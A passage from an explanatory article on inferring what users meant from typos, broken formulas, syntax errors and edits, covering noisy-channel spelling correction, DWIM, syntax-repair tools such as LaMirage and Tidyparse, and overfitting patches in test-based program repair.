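# Inferring what a user meant from flawed inputs and from edits, and correcting generated work to match

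## What does it mean to correct something to match what its user meant?

People make mistakes when they tell software what to do, and they edit its output when it is not what they wanted. Correcting the work to match what they meant involves inferring the intended result from the mistake or edit, then changing the work to match. Programmers have built systems that attempt this since the 1960s. Spelling correctors are the most familiar, and others repair spreadsheet formulas and programs. People now ask language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write prose and code) to do all of these jobs.

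Here, an *artefact* is a piece of work that a model or tool produces or corrects, such as a program, a formula, a document or a drawing. *Intent* is what the user wanted the artefact to be or do, whether or not they stated it correctly, and no system observes it directly.

### A missing bracket and a changed date

Suppose a shopkeeper keeps orders in a spreadsheet. Cell B2 holds the price of an item, C2 the cost of packing one item, and D2 the number ordered. The shopkeeper types `=(B2+C2*D2` to calculate the total. The closing bracket is missing, so the formula is an *erroneous input*, meaning something the user supplied that is invalid or does not match what they meant.

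Adding a closing bracket after C2 gives `=(B2+C2)*D2`, while adding it at the end gives `=(B2+C2*D2)`. Each is a *candidate repair*, one of the possible corrections a system chooses among. For three items at a price of 10 with packing at 2, the first gives 36 and the second gives 16, because the second counts the price only once.

*Edit distance* is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. A *minimal-change repair* is a correction that a system chooses because no other valid candidate changes less. Both candidates here are at distance one from what the shopkeeper typed, so this rule cannot decide between 36 and 16. But the stray bracket suggests that the shopkeeper meant to group the addition, because spreadsheets multiply before they add and a person who wanted 16 had no reason to open a bracket.

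Real broken formulas tend to be informative in the same way. *Neurosymbolic Repair for Low-Code Formula Languages* (Bavishi, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) studied faulty formulas from help forums and from Microsoft's product teams. Most had the essential parts in the correct order, and the errors were usually in punctuation. *FLAME* (2023), which describes a small language model for spreadsheet formulas, gives the example `=IF(ISERROR(G6*1.2, ""))`. The brackets balance, but one is in the wrong place, so ISERROR, which tests a single value for an error, receives two arguments. Moving the bracket gives `=IF(ISERROR(G6*1.2), "")` and keeps everything else the writer typed.

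In the second case, the evidence comes from a correction rather than a broken input. A user asks an AI model for a project report, and the report gives dates in the form 03/04/2026. The user changes the first one to "3 April 2026" and leaves the rest. This is a *user edit*, a change the user makes to an artefact by hand instead of asking for it in words. The user saw one version and replaced it with another, so the difference between the two suggests what they wanted.

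It is less clear how widely the user meant the edit to apply. The user may have wanted only this date written out, perhaps because it is a deadline. They may want every date in the report in that form, or every date in anything the model writes for them. If the model had meant 4 March, the edit also corrects a fact, and changing the format of the other dates would not be enough. What the user left unchanged is also evidence. Someone who rewrites a later paragraph but leaves three numeric dates in it unchanged probably cared only about the first date.

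### Valid, passing a check, and wanted

Three goals are easy to confuse: making the artefact valid, making it pass a check, and making it what the user wanted. The shopkeeper's formula, `=(B2+C2*D2)`, is valid because the spreadsheet accepts it and returns a number. It may also pass a check, since it gives the correct total of 12 if the shopkeeper tries it on an order for a single item. But it isn't what the shopkeeper wanted, because it undercharges by 20 on an order for three.

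A check is one form of *specification*, which is any statement of what the artefact must satisfy. A specification can be a description, a set of examples, tests, a formal property, or a reward function (a numerical score of a learning system's performance). It is somebody's attempt to write down what they intend, and it can be incomplete or wrong.

Even a user's own approval may not show that a correction matches what they meant. For *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs*, Singha, Boateng and colleagues (2025) built a test set of formulas that produce runtime errors such as `#DIV/0!`, the message for division by zero. Each correct formula had to remove the error and fit the purpose the user had described. They collected starting examples from posts on MrExcel, a help forum, with a reply marked as the accepted answer, and ran the accepted formulas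 to confirm that the error disappeared. Some of these formulas were still wrong for the stated purpose, so annotators replaced them by hand.

Only a third of the samples in the first round of review met all the requirements, though the samples included posts whose tables the software had extracted badly. The annotators rewrote some users' requests to make them more explicit and dropped some examples as too ambiguous, so the "intent" in the finished data is partly a reconstruction by other people. The first suggestion from Bavishi and colleagues' system matched the hand-labelled repair for 174 of 200 Excel formulas. Matching those repairs is a much better measure than counting formulas that run, but it also relies on the labellers having understood the writer.

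### Likelihood and prior

The bracket and the date call for the same kind of reasoning. Let *x* stand for the evidence, a mistake or an edit, and *w* for a result the user might have intended. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / P(x)

where P(w | x) reads "the probability of w given x". The term P(x) is the same for every candidate, so it makes no difference to their order, and the rule shortens to

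P(w | x) ∝ P(x | w) × P(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, P(x | w), is the *likelihood*, which is the probability of observing the input or edit x if the user meant the result w. The second, P(w), is the *prior*, which is the probability that the user meant w before we consider x.

For the shopkeeper, the likelihood favours `=(B2+C2)*D2`, since a person who wanted the other result would seldom have typed an opening bracket. The prior may favour it too. If the rows below already contain `=(B3+C3)*D3` and `=(B4+C4)*D4`, that reading is almost certain. For the report, the likelihood depends on how often people who want every date changed stop after changing one, which somebody has to estimate. The prior depends on what the system knows about the user and the kind of report.

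In these terms, choosing by edit distance is a crude version of the rule. It assumes that a slip that takes fewer edits is always more probable, treats all slips of the same size as equally probable, and ignores the prior.

### The misspelling "acress"

Researchers first worked out the rule with real numbers for this kind of problem in spelling correction. *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) describes *correct*, a program they wrote at AT&T Bell Laboratories that took words the Unix spelling checker had rejected and ranked possible corrections by probability. The *noisy channel* is the assumption that the typist knows which word they want and noise corrupts it on the way to the keyboard. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes the corrector's job as modelling that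 channel and then finding the word most likely to have gone into it.

The program first listed every known word that differed from the typo by one inserted, deleted or substituted letter, or by one swap of neighbouring letters. (Plain edit distance would count a swap as two edits.) It found six such words for "acress".

| Intended word | Slip that would produce "acress" | Occurrences in 44 million words of news | Likelihood of the slip, per million chances | Final probability |
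|---|---|---|---|---|
| acres | an extra *s*, in either of two places | 2,879 | 32 and 34 | 45% |
| actress | *t* left out | 1,343 | 117 | 37% |
| across | *e* typed for *o* | 8,436 | 9.3 | 18% |
| access | *r* typed for *c* | 2,280 | 0.2 | 0% |
| caress | *c* and *a* reversed | 4 | 1.6 | 0% |
| cress | *a* added at the front | 0 | 1.4 | 0% |

Kernighan and colleagues estimated the prior from word counts in a year of the Associated Press newswire. They added 0.5 to each count so that a word missing from the newswire, such as "cress", would not have a probability of zero. They estimated the likelihood from counts of particular slips. Leaving out a *t* after a *c*, for instance, happened 55 times in 470,000 chances. They had no list of typos with known corrections, so they first treated all slips as equally likely and ran the program on the newswire's typos. They then counted the slips its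 corrections implied and repeated the process with the new counts.

For "actress", 1,343.5 times 55/470,000 is 0.157. The two routes to "acres" give 0.092 and 0.098, or 0.190 together, and "across" gives 0.077. Dividing each by the total gives the percentages. Multiplying likelihood by word frequency puts "acres" first, whereas likelihood alone would put "actress" first and word frequency alone "across".

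All three methods ignore the sentence, which described somebody as a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her. The writer meant "actress". Kernighan and colleagues called the case unusually difficult and said the program would need a much better prior to handle it, for example one in which "whose" is more plausible after "actress" than after "acres".

Jurafsky and Martin repeated the calculation with the same probabilities for typing slips but with word counts from 404 million words of contemporary American English. This change alone moved "across" into first place, narrowly ahead of "actress". They then replaced the single-word prior with one that used the neighbouring words. "Versatile" did not help, since "actress" and "across" were equally probable after it. But "whose" was more than 160 times as probable after "actress" as after "across", so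 the calculation correctly chose "actress".

To test the program, Kernighan and colleagues took 564 typos that each had exactly two candidate corrections and asked three judges which word the writer had intended. They kept the 329 cases in which at least two judges chose the same candidate. The program agreed with the majority in 87% of these, compared with 80% without the prior, 75% without the likelihood, and 52% when always taking the first word on the list. So each factor adds information that the other lacks. The judges, scored against one another, reached 96% to 99%, but they had a line or two of surrounding text, which the program did not, and were very reluctant to vote without it. In a follow-up, *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, Church and Gale (1991) improved the program significantly by adding neighbouring words, but this required careful estimates for word combinations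 that their data did not contain, and some of the estimation methods they tried were useless.

The judges also decided that about a fifth of the "typos" were good words that the spelling checker had wrongly rejected. A corrector therefore has to allow for the possibility that the user meant exactly what they typed, and the same rule can accommodate this. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare but real word for muscular strength. They assume that people type 95% of words correctly, so someone who meant "thew" would type it with probability 0.95, while someone who meant "the" would type "thew" with probability only 0.000007. But "the" is nearly five million times as probable as "thew" after "two of", so it is about 35 times as likely to be the intended word. If the typist made slips forty times less often, the same calculation would favour leaving "thew"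 alone.

### DWIM

Two decades before *correct*, Warren Teitelman built a corrector for programmers that used no explicit probabilities. It was called DWIM, short for "do what I mean", and was part of a system for writing programs in Lisp at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts. Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) dates DWIM's introduction to 1968, while Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* (2008) dates it to 1970. Teitelman recalled working one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. He thought any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing without knowing what the program was for, so the computer should be able to understand it too.

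Lisp normally stopped with an error when it reached a name it did not recognise. With DWIM switched on, it first compared the name with a list of words suited to the context, allowing for common typing errors such as doubled and transposed letters. If the match was very close, DWIM made the correction, printed a notice and let the program continue; otherwise it asked the user to approve the nearest match. The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual shows a short definition of the factorial function with five faults: two misspelled names, a 0 and a 9 typed in place of brackets because shift was not pressed, and an extra bracket. When the user asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM repairs each fault as the program reaches it, and the program returns 6.

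DWIM used rough versions of both halves of the rule. Its list of functions the user often called served as a prior, and its built-in knowledge of typing errors served as a likelihood. That knowledge was tied to particular equipment. On the Model 33 teletype, the left bracket shared a key with 8. Gabriel and Steele recount in *Evolution of Lisp* that DWIM had to change when keyboards with the bracket above the 9 became common.

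Users of MacLisp, a rival system, also complained, "rightly or wrongly" in the words of Gabriel and Steele, that DWIM seemed tuned to Teitelman's own typing mistakes, and they expanded the name as "Do What Teitelman Means". FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, agrees that he first wrote it to fix his own errors and adds that it often botched typos in a different style. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual claims the opposite, that DWIM almost never miscorrected, and cites experience with a large number of users. Neither side offers counts, so the dispute is hard to settle now. The complaint is at least plausible, because a likelihood that fits one typist's mistakes can rank the candidate corrections wrongly for another. DWIM could also make unwanted corrections when there was no typo. *Medley Forgiveness*, in Medley for the Novice, a beginner's guide to a later version of the system, warns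 that if a user misuses a function with a hyphenated name such as MY-FUNCTION, DWIM may treat the name as an attempt to subtract FUNCTION from MY.

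## Why is the smallest valid fix to a broken input often not the intended one?

Someone who leaves out a bracket or mistypes a keyword has usually got nearly everything else right, so it makes sense to look for a repair close to what they typed. Classical error-correcting parsers (tools that work out the grammatical structure of code and repair errors in it) go further and choose the closest valid version. By Bayes' rule, this is the best choice only under certain conditions, which real mistakes often don't meet.

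### When the nearest repair is the most probable

Suppose every valid result is equally probable before the system considers the input. Suppose also that each edit separating the input from the intended result is an independent slip, and that every slip has the same small probability, ε. If an input *x* is *d* edits away from a result *w*, its likelihood is then roughly proportional to ε^d, meaning ε multiplied by itself *d* times. The prior is the same for every candidate and drops out, which leaves

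P(w | x) ∝ ε^d

Since ε is less than 1, each extra edit makes a candidate less probable, so the nearest valid string is the most probable intent. Minimal-change repair is therefore a special case of Bayes' rule.

If some results are more common than others, the prior has to come back in:

P(w | x) ∝ ε^d × P(w)

If each extra edit multiplies a candidate's probability by ε, a repair that needs one more edit is more probable whenever its result is more than 1/ε times as common. For example, if ε is 1/100 and the two-edit result is 500 times as common as the one-edit result, the two-edit repair is 500/100, or five, times as probable. If the two-edit result were only 50 times as common, the one-edit repair would be twice as probable.

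*Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (Considine, 2025) illustrates one step of a repair method with the broken Python assignment `y = f ) x`. Replacing the bracket with a plus sign, a comma or a dot gives valid Python in one edit. Changing the line to `y = f(x)` takes two edits, reversing the bracket and adding a closing one at the end. Most readers would still choose the two-edit repair, because Python programmers often assign the result of a function call, and typing one bracket for the other is an easier slip than typing a bracket for a plus sign.

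Some slips are also more likely than others. *SYNSHINE* (Ahmed, Ledesma and Devanbu, 2021) shows a beginner's Java program, in a class called Multiplication, with the line `int res = a x b;`. Changing the `x` to `*`, `+` or `-` takes one edit in each case, so edit distance can't separate them. The likelihood of each slip favors `*`, since many school textbooks write multiplication with an "x" and hardly anyone types an "x" for a plus sign. Bavishi and colleagues built a rough version of this idea into LaMirage, their system for repairing formulas. It treats punctuation as unreliable and most other symbols as reliable, and its general search inserts and deletes only the unreliable ones.

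Slips aren't independent either. A programmer used to another language may write `else if` where Python requires `elif`. This is one mistake, but correcting it takes two token edits, a substitution and a deletion. Diekmann and Tratt (2018), in *Don't Panic! Better, Fewer, Syntax Errors for LR Parsers*, found that many of the worst files in a large collection of faulty Java repeated the same bad fragment with small variations. They suspected that programmers had copied and pasted a line several times before checking whether it was valid. If the first copy is wrong, the second almost certainly is too, so multiplying by ε for each error would make the true explanation look far too improbable.

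Even if all the assumptions hold, the nearest candidate can be the best single guess and still probably be wrong. Suppose one valid string is one edit away and 300 are two edits away, with ε at 1/100 and a flat prior. Each of the 300 is a hundredth as probable as the nearest string, but together they are three times as probable, so the nearest string has a 25% chance of being the intended one. In practice, the number of valid candidates grows quickly with distance. In Python snippets of 10 to 19 tokens, Considine found that one-edit repairs could alter about a tenth of the positions on average, while three-edit repairs could alter about half.

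### How often people's own fixes exceed the minimum

Considine also measured how far people's repairs are from the minimum, using 20,500 pairs of Python snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each pair has a snippet with a syntax error and a person's fix for it. Considine converted the snippets into tokens, the words and symbols of the language, and replaced every name, number and piece of quoted text with a placeholder. Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes a whole token. Considine kept only the pairs in which the broken snippet had fewer than 80 tokens and the fix took fewer than four edits, which left slightly more than 6,800 pairs, about a third.

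In about 54% of these pairs, the person's fix used the fewest edits that could produce valid Python. In 35% it took one more edit than the minimum, and in 11% it took two more. A rule that always chooses a nearest candidate would therefore miss the recorded fix at least 46% of the time, even on short snippets with small fixes. In practice it would miss more often, because several valid strings are often tied for nearest.

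The filter affects these figures. A broken snippet needs at least one edit and no fix in the sample has more than three, so no fix can exceed the minimum by more than two. The 11% must all be snippets that one edit could have made valid but where the person made three. Larger fixes have more room to exceed the minimum, so the share of non-minimal fixes might well be higher in the full collection, but Considine doesn't report it. The placeholders also hide any mistake where someone typed one name for another.

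Beginners' mistakes are often simpler. Ahmed and colleagues used 1.7 million pairs of faulty and corrected Java programs from Blackbox, an archive of code from BlueJ editor users who agree to share their work, most of them students. A single-token edit fixes about 57% of the programs. No fix can be smaller than one edit, so for these programs the intended fix is among the nearest candidates, but the nearest-candidate rule must still choose between ties. Ahmed and colleagues built SYNSHINE, a repair tool for beginners' Java that combines a language model with the compiler's error messages. Its first suggestion was wrong for about 25% of 100,000 programs with single-token errors, even though the correct fix was always one edit away.

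### Equally small repairs

One of LaMirage's examples shows how a tie arises. It comes from a real user of PowerFx, the formula language of Microsoft's Power Apps, a tool for building business software with little programming. The user wanted to store the value of LunchSeminar in a variable if it wasn't empty, and wrote:

`If (!IsBlank(LunchSeminar, UpdateContext(LunchSeminarVar : LunchSeminar)))`

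The compiler reported an error at the colon, although the first mistake comes earlier. IsBlank takes exactly one argument, so it needs a closing bracket after the first LunchSeminar. After that edit, two more can produce either of these formulas:

`If (!IsBlank(LunchSeminar), UpdateContext(LunchSeminarVar.LunchSeminar()))`

`If (!IsBlank(LunchSeminar), UpdateContext({LunchSeminarVar : LunchSeminar}))`

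The first fix changes the colon to a dot and adds an opening bracket, which turns the user's value into a function call. The second puts curly brackets around the variable and its value, which PowerFx requires, though the user didn't know this. Both are three edits from the original, but only the second stores the value as the user intended.

LaMirage finds such candidates by reading the formula until the grammar doesn't let it continue. It then backs up past a few reliable tokens and tries different punctuation from there, making at most three edits. If this produces nothing, a neural network suggests other places where the error might be. Rules written for each formula language cover what a grammar can't express, such as how many arguments a function takes. LaMirage sorts the surviving candidates by edit distance and breaks ties with CodeBERT, a language model for code that Bavishi and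 colleagues trained further on working formulas. In this case, CodeBERT ranked the version with curly brackets first.

How much tie-breaking matters depends on the language. LaMirage's first choice was right for 170 of 200 PowerFx formulas with CodeBERT and about 151 on average without it. For Excel, the average stayed at 174 of 200 without CodeBERT because fewer candidates were tied. The language-specific rules mattered more for Excel, where removing them cut the score to 138.

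These were strong results in 2022. The best competing system was Codex-Edit, an OpenAI model for revising code released that March, and its top suggestion was correct for 147 Excel formulas and 106 PowerFx formulas. One of its errors shows that a repair can also follow the prior too closely. Given `=LEN(MID(A2,1,SEARCH("<",A2))`, which lacks only a closing bracket, Codex-Edit returned `=LEN(MID(A2,1,SEARCH("<",A2)-1))`. The result looks natural because people often subtract 1 to take the text before a marker. But the user typed nothing to suggest the subtraction, and it changes the answer.

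Bavishi and colleagues define the problem as finding the most probable valid formula within a set edit distance of the broken one, so a common formula three edits away can rank above a rare one that is one edit away. Their program, LaMirage, instead ranks formulas by distance first and uses probability only to break ties, so it always ranks the one-edit formula higher.

Diekmann and Tratt handle ties differently, by letting the programmer choose. Given the Java line `int x y;`, their algorithm lists three possible repairs: delete `y`, insert a comma, or insert an equals sign. Each takes one edit, and the grammar gives no reason to prefer any of them. The standard Java compiler instead assumes a semicolon is missing before `y`, then reports a second error caused by that assumption.

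The algorithm starts where parsing fails and tries repairs made of insertions and deletions, beginning with those that use the fewest edits. It has no substitutions, so replacing a token takes two edits. Once a repair lets the parser read three more tokens, the algorithm stops trying larger repairs and finds all the others of the same size that work. It then checks how far each one lets the parser continue, up to 250 tokens, and keeps those that get furthest.

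The algorithm found valid repairs for 98.38% of 200,000 faulty Java files from Blackbox, each within half a second. Diekmann and Tratt couldn't judge so many repairs by hand, and they warn that a repair may be very different from the fix the user considers right. The parser often notices an error well after where the programmer made it, as with a missing closing curly bracket.

One of their own examples shows what can go wrong:

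`T x = 2 +`
`T y = 3;`

The algorithm finds three one-edit repairs and keeps just one, inserting a comma before `y`, because only that one lets the parser read the rest of the file. The code becomes `T x = 2 + T, y = 3;`, which adds 2 to T. But T is a type, and the layout suggests two separate declarations, the first of them unfinished. Completing the first declaration takes at least two edits, such as inserting a number and a semicolon, so the programmer won't find that fix in a list of all the smallest repairs.

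Such a list can also be far too long. Diekmann and Tratt report that the faulty expression `x = f(""a""b);` has 23,067 minimum-cost repairs, since many Java keywords fit in several places. When Bavishi and colleagues ran the algorithm on their 200 Excel and 200 PowerFx formulas, its first repair was right for 97 and 98 of them, respectively. One of its first five repairs was right for only 108 and 113. They attribute many of the failures to formulas that needed edits far from where the parser stopped.

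### Searching past the minimum

Considine's repair tool, Tidyparse, originally produced minimal repairs ranked by edit distance, according to the summary of a talk at SPLASH 2022, a programming conference. The later version also searches for repairs that need one more edit than the minimum, and it ranks the candidates by estimated probability.

The tool first builds a compact description of every token sequence within a given number of edits of the broken one. This description is an *automaton*, a network of states with permitted moves between them. Each state records how many of the original tokens the tool has processed and how many edits it has used. Copying a token moves forward without using an edit, while inserting, substituting or deleting a token uses one. Any path that ends within the edit limit produces a nearby sequence, but most of these sequences are not valid Python.

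Next, Tidyparse combines this network with the grammar. For each pair of states, it finds which grammatical units, such as an expression or a statement, a path between them can spell. If a path from state A to state B can spell one unit, a path from B to C can spell another, and the grammar allows the two to combine into a larger unit, then a path from A to C can spell the larger one. The tool repeats this until it finds nothing new. If a path from the start to a permitted end state can spell a whole program, at least one repair exists, and a second pass recovers every repair.

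Suppose the only valid strings are balanced brackets and someone types `())`. Substitution alone can't fix this because a balanced string has an even length. Deleting a closing bracket gives `()`, and inserting an opening one gives `(())` or `()()`. Those three strings are the only valid repairs within one edit. For Python, Tidyparse finds the smallest edit distance at which any repair exists, adds one, and builds the set of all valid repairs within that distance.

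The set of valid repairs within range can be enormous, so Tidyparse searches for the most promising ones first. It builds candidates one token at a time, keeping to those that can still become valid repairs within range. To choose which to extend first, it uses a fast statistical model that Considine fitted to about 6.1 million Python snippets. The model estimates how common a piece of code is, regardless of what the user typed, so it supplies a prior but no likelihood. Tidyparse keeps up to 512 of the most probable candidates.

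In the last step, a small neural network ranks the candidates by comparing each one with the broken snippet, token by token. Labels mark which tokens match and which the repair inserts, substitutes or deletes. Considine trained the network on 4,586 of the Stack Overflow pairs to score the person's fix above the other candidates, so it can learn which slips people tend to make as well as which results they tend to want.

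Considine tested Tidyparse on the other 2,238 pairs, with a limit of ten seconds each:

| Where the person's fix appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 659 | 29% |
| Second to tenth | 626 | 28% |
| Retrieved, but below tenth | 349 | 16% |
| Never retrieved | 604 | 27% |

The fix was among the first ten suggestions in 1,285 cases (57%), nearly twice as often as it was the first suggestion. This suggests that ranking is a large part of the difficulty.

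The 604 retrieval failures have a different cause. Tidyparse retrieved every fix of one or two edits, but only a third to a half of those with three. If any repair needs just one edit, the tool stops searching at two, so it misses a three-edit fix. These are the same kind of cases as the 11% in the wider sample, but they make up more of the test set because Considine balanced it across lengths and edit distances. Searching further could recover these fixes, though better ranking could not. However, Considine found that the sets of candidate repairs soon become too large to list in full, and the memory they need rises sharply.

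Considine compared Tidyparse with three other systems on the same test set. Seq2Parse (Sakkas, Endres and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to guide an error-correcting parser. Break-It-Fix-It (BIFI) trains one neural network to break working code and another to repair it. The third system was GPT-5.4 mini, a small general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The table gives the share of first suggestions that matched the person's fix, as a range over snippets of different lengths.

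| System | One-edit fixes | Two-edit fixes | Three-edit fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidyparse | 27–58% | 35–48% | 11–24% |
| Seq2Parse | 21–41% | 10–14% | 2–9% |
| BIFI | 18–33% | 11–21% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40–63% | 4–22% | 3–10% |

Tidyparse's lead comes mainly from fixes that take more than one edit. Overall, it did slightly better on two-edit fixes than on one-edit fixes, while the other systems did much worse on two-edit fixes. GPT-5.4 mini was the best of the four on one-edit fixes in snippets of 20 tokens or more.

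The language model's sharp drop may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for the "smallest syntactic repair" likely to be what the author intended. The model also had only one attempt at each input, and it received token sequences with placeholders for names and text, which gave it far less evidence about what the author was doing than ordinary source code would have. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well language models repair code in normal use, and it doesn't cover larger models.

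Considine argues that earlier systems failed mostly because they generated too few candidates. The results for BIFI support this. Even with up to 20,000 attempts per snippet, BIFI produced the person's fix in only 60–70% of one-edit cases and 21–52% of two-edit cases, while Tidyparse retrieved the fix in all of these cases. But Tidyparse's first choice was wrong in 60% of the cases where it had retrieved the fix, so a system also needs to rank its candidates well.

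### More than one acceptable fix

All of these scores depend on matching one recorded fix, and the person who wrote the broken snippet might have accepted others. One of Considine's examples contains two classes with nothing inside them, which Python doesn't allow. The person fixed them by putting `pass`, an instruction to do nothing, in each. Three dots would have worked equally well, but Considine's test would count them as a failure.

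Sakkas and colleagues found that Seq2Parse reproduced the user's exact fix in about one case in three, yet people judged its repairs to be almost as good as those written by humans. If the same is true of Tidyparse, the 29% for its first suggestion understates how often it is useful. The 46% of non-minimal fixes may likewise include cases where people tidied up other things while correcting the error, and a smaller repair might have satisfied them.

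Ratings like those for Seq2Parse show only that a repair is plausible, though, not that the user intended it, so they don't establish that minimal repairs are usually fine. Both repairs of the shopkeeper's formula would look plausible to a reader who didn't know that every item needs packing.

Exact matching can also overstate how good a repair is. Considine's test replaces names with placeholders, so a repair that inserts a name counts as correct if it puts a placeholder in the right position, even though the programmer still has to supply the name. Tidyparse also checks only the grammar, so a repair that matches exactly under this test may combine values of incompatible types and fail as soon as the program runs.

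Bavishi and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding formulas for which they couldn't identify a single correct repair. This makes a match more meaningful, but it also removes the most ambiguous mistakes, where intent is hardest to infer. LaMirage's 87% on Excel therefore applies to errors that an informed reader can resolve. It isn't comparable with Tidyparse's 29%, which comes from a test set that Considine deliberately balanced to include larger fixes. Neither Bavishi and colleagues nor Considine asked the people who made the mistakes which candidate repairs they would have accepted.

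## Why can a small patch pass every test and still be wrong?

A repair that satisfies the grammar may still give the wrong answer when the program runs. Programmers check for this with tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Test-based program repair tries to fix a faulty program automatically by searching for a *patch*, or change to the code, that makes every test pass. An *overfitting patch* passes all the available tests but is wrong on other inputs. Early repair tools produced far more overfitting patches than correct ones.

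### Six tests for a triangle program

Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022), in a survey of program repair, use a short program that takes the three sides of a triangle, a, b and c, and names its type. The program first rejects any side that isn't positive, then checks whether all three sides are equal. The next line decides whether the triangle is isosceles:

`else if (a == b || b == c)`

The symbol `||` means "or". The program calls every remaining triangle scalene. The programmer forgot to compare a with c, and one of the six tests shows it:

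| Sides (a, b, c) | Expected answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 1 | invalid | invalid |
| 2, 2, 2 | equilateral | equilateral |
| 2, 2, 3 | isosceles | isosceles |
| 2, 3, 2 | isosceles | scalene |
| 3, 2, 2 | isosceles | isosceles |
| 2, 3, 4 | scalene | scalene |

A repair tool begins by looking for suspect code. One early method scores each line as

suspicion = F / (F + P)

where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that run it. The only failing test runs the isosceles condition, and so do three of the five passing tests, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.63. The last line, which returns "scalene", scores 0.83 because only one passing test reaches it. The tool works down the list, moving on when it finds no patch for a line. If it can change only conditions, it starts with the isosceles one, which scores highest among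 them.

Next, the tool generates changes to that line and runs the tests on each. Suppose it replaces the second `b` with 2:

`else if (a == b || 2 == c)`

All six tests now pass, because c happens to be 2 in both of the isosceles tests where a and b differ. But the program now calls a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 2 isosceles. It also misclassifies 3, 5, 5, which it got right before the patch, and still misclassifies 5, 3, 5, which is the original fault with different numbers.

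The correct patch adds four tokens, `|| a == c`, to the condition, while the wrong patch substitutes one. Changing the second `==` to `>=` also takes one substitution and passes all six tests, but it classifies a triangle with sides 3, 4, 2 as isosceles. A repair method that prefers the smallest change would therefore choose a wrong patch, even though Gao and colleagues consider the tests a reasonable set for these requirements.

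The program has another fault. It calls 1, 2, 9 scalene, although no triangle has those sides. No test covers this case, so a tool that relies on the tests gets no evidence of the fault.

### What early repair tools produced

GenProg, one of the best-known early program repair tools, creates variants of a program by deleting statements and copying in others from elsewhere in the same program. It favours the variants that pass the most tests, combines and changes them, and repeats this until one passes every test or time runs out. Its developers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, for about $8 each.

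Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked these patches and patches from two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test, and correct if the patch also removed the defect.

| Tool | Bugs considered | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
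|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from reported to plausible, came from faulty checking. Some test scripts checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, so the tools accepted patches that produced wrong output. The second drop came from overfitting. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting code or making the program stop early. Removing the code where a test fails often stops the failure, and the other tests still pass if none of them checks what that code was for. Some of these patches removed features that users wanted, and some introduced security vulnerabilities.

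Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how well deletion alone would work. It found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools.

They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed its wrong patches, and it produced no patches. The better tests filtered out wrong patches, but they couldn't help GenProg find correct ones that it couldn't build or that its search was too inefficient to reach. SPR, a later tool with a richer set of possible changes, had correct patches in its search space for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those were also in GenProg's.

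These numbers are harder to interpret because Qi and colleagues concluded from the projects' records that 36 of the benchmark's 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes by the developers to what the program should do. In those cases the old code was not a flawed attempt at the new behaviour, so there is much less reason to stay close to it.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting in a more controlled way. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from a beginners' course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one generated to exercise every branch of a correct solution. GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) used the instructor's tests to find patches, and the researchers then ran the second set on the patched programs.

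Each tool patched more than half of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break something than to improve it, because there were few failures left to fix and many passing tests that a patch could break. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. But the students could see only how many tests they had passed, so they can't have been writing code to suit particular inputs.

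### DirectFix and the smallest change

After GenProg finds a patch, it can remove the edits that aren't needed to pass the tests. Smith and colleagues found that this did not reduce overfitting. That isn't surprising, because a wrong patch is usually still wrong after trimming. DirectFix, a repair tool from 2015, instead considers size during the search and chooses the smallest patch it can express that passes the tests.

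As Gao and colleagues describe it, DirectFix treats a program as a circuit whose components are variables, constants and operators. It translates the program and its tests into logical constraints and gives them to a *constraint solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The hard constraints, which any solution must satisfy, require the patched program to be well formed and pass every test. Each soft constraint is satisfied if a particular part of the original program is kept. The solver satisfies all the hard constraints and as many of the soft ones as it can.

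Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, give an example where the faulty expression is `x - y` and the only test sets x to 1 and y to 2 and expects 1. Both `y - x` and `x` pass. The solver may prefer `y - x` because it keeps the minus sign. But if x were 3 and y were 5, the two expressions would give 2 and 3, and the test doesn't show which result the programmer wanted. Preferring `y - x` assumes that a programmer who wrote a subtraction meant to subtract.

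Gao and colleagues argue that small patches overfit less because they have less room for special cases. Their example is a function that should report whether a character occurs in a string of length k. It checks the string one position at a time in a loop, returning TRUE at the first match and FALSE if the loop ends without one. The loop continues while `i < k-1`, where `i` is the position counted from zero, so it never checks the last character.

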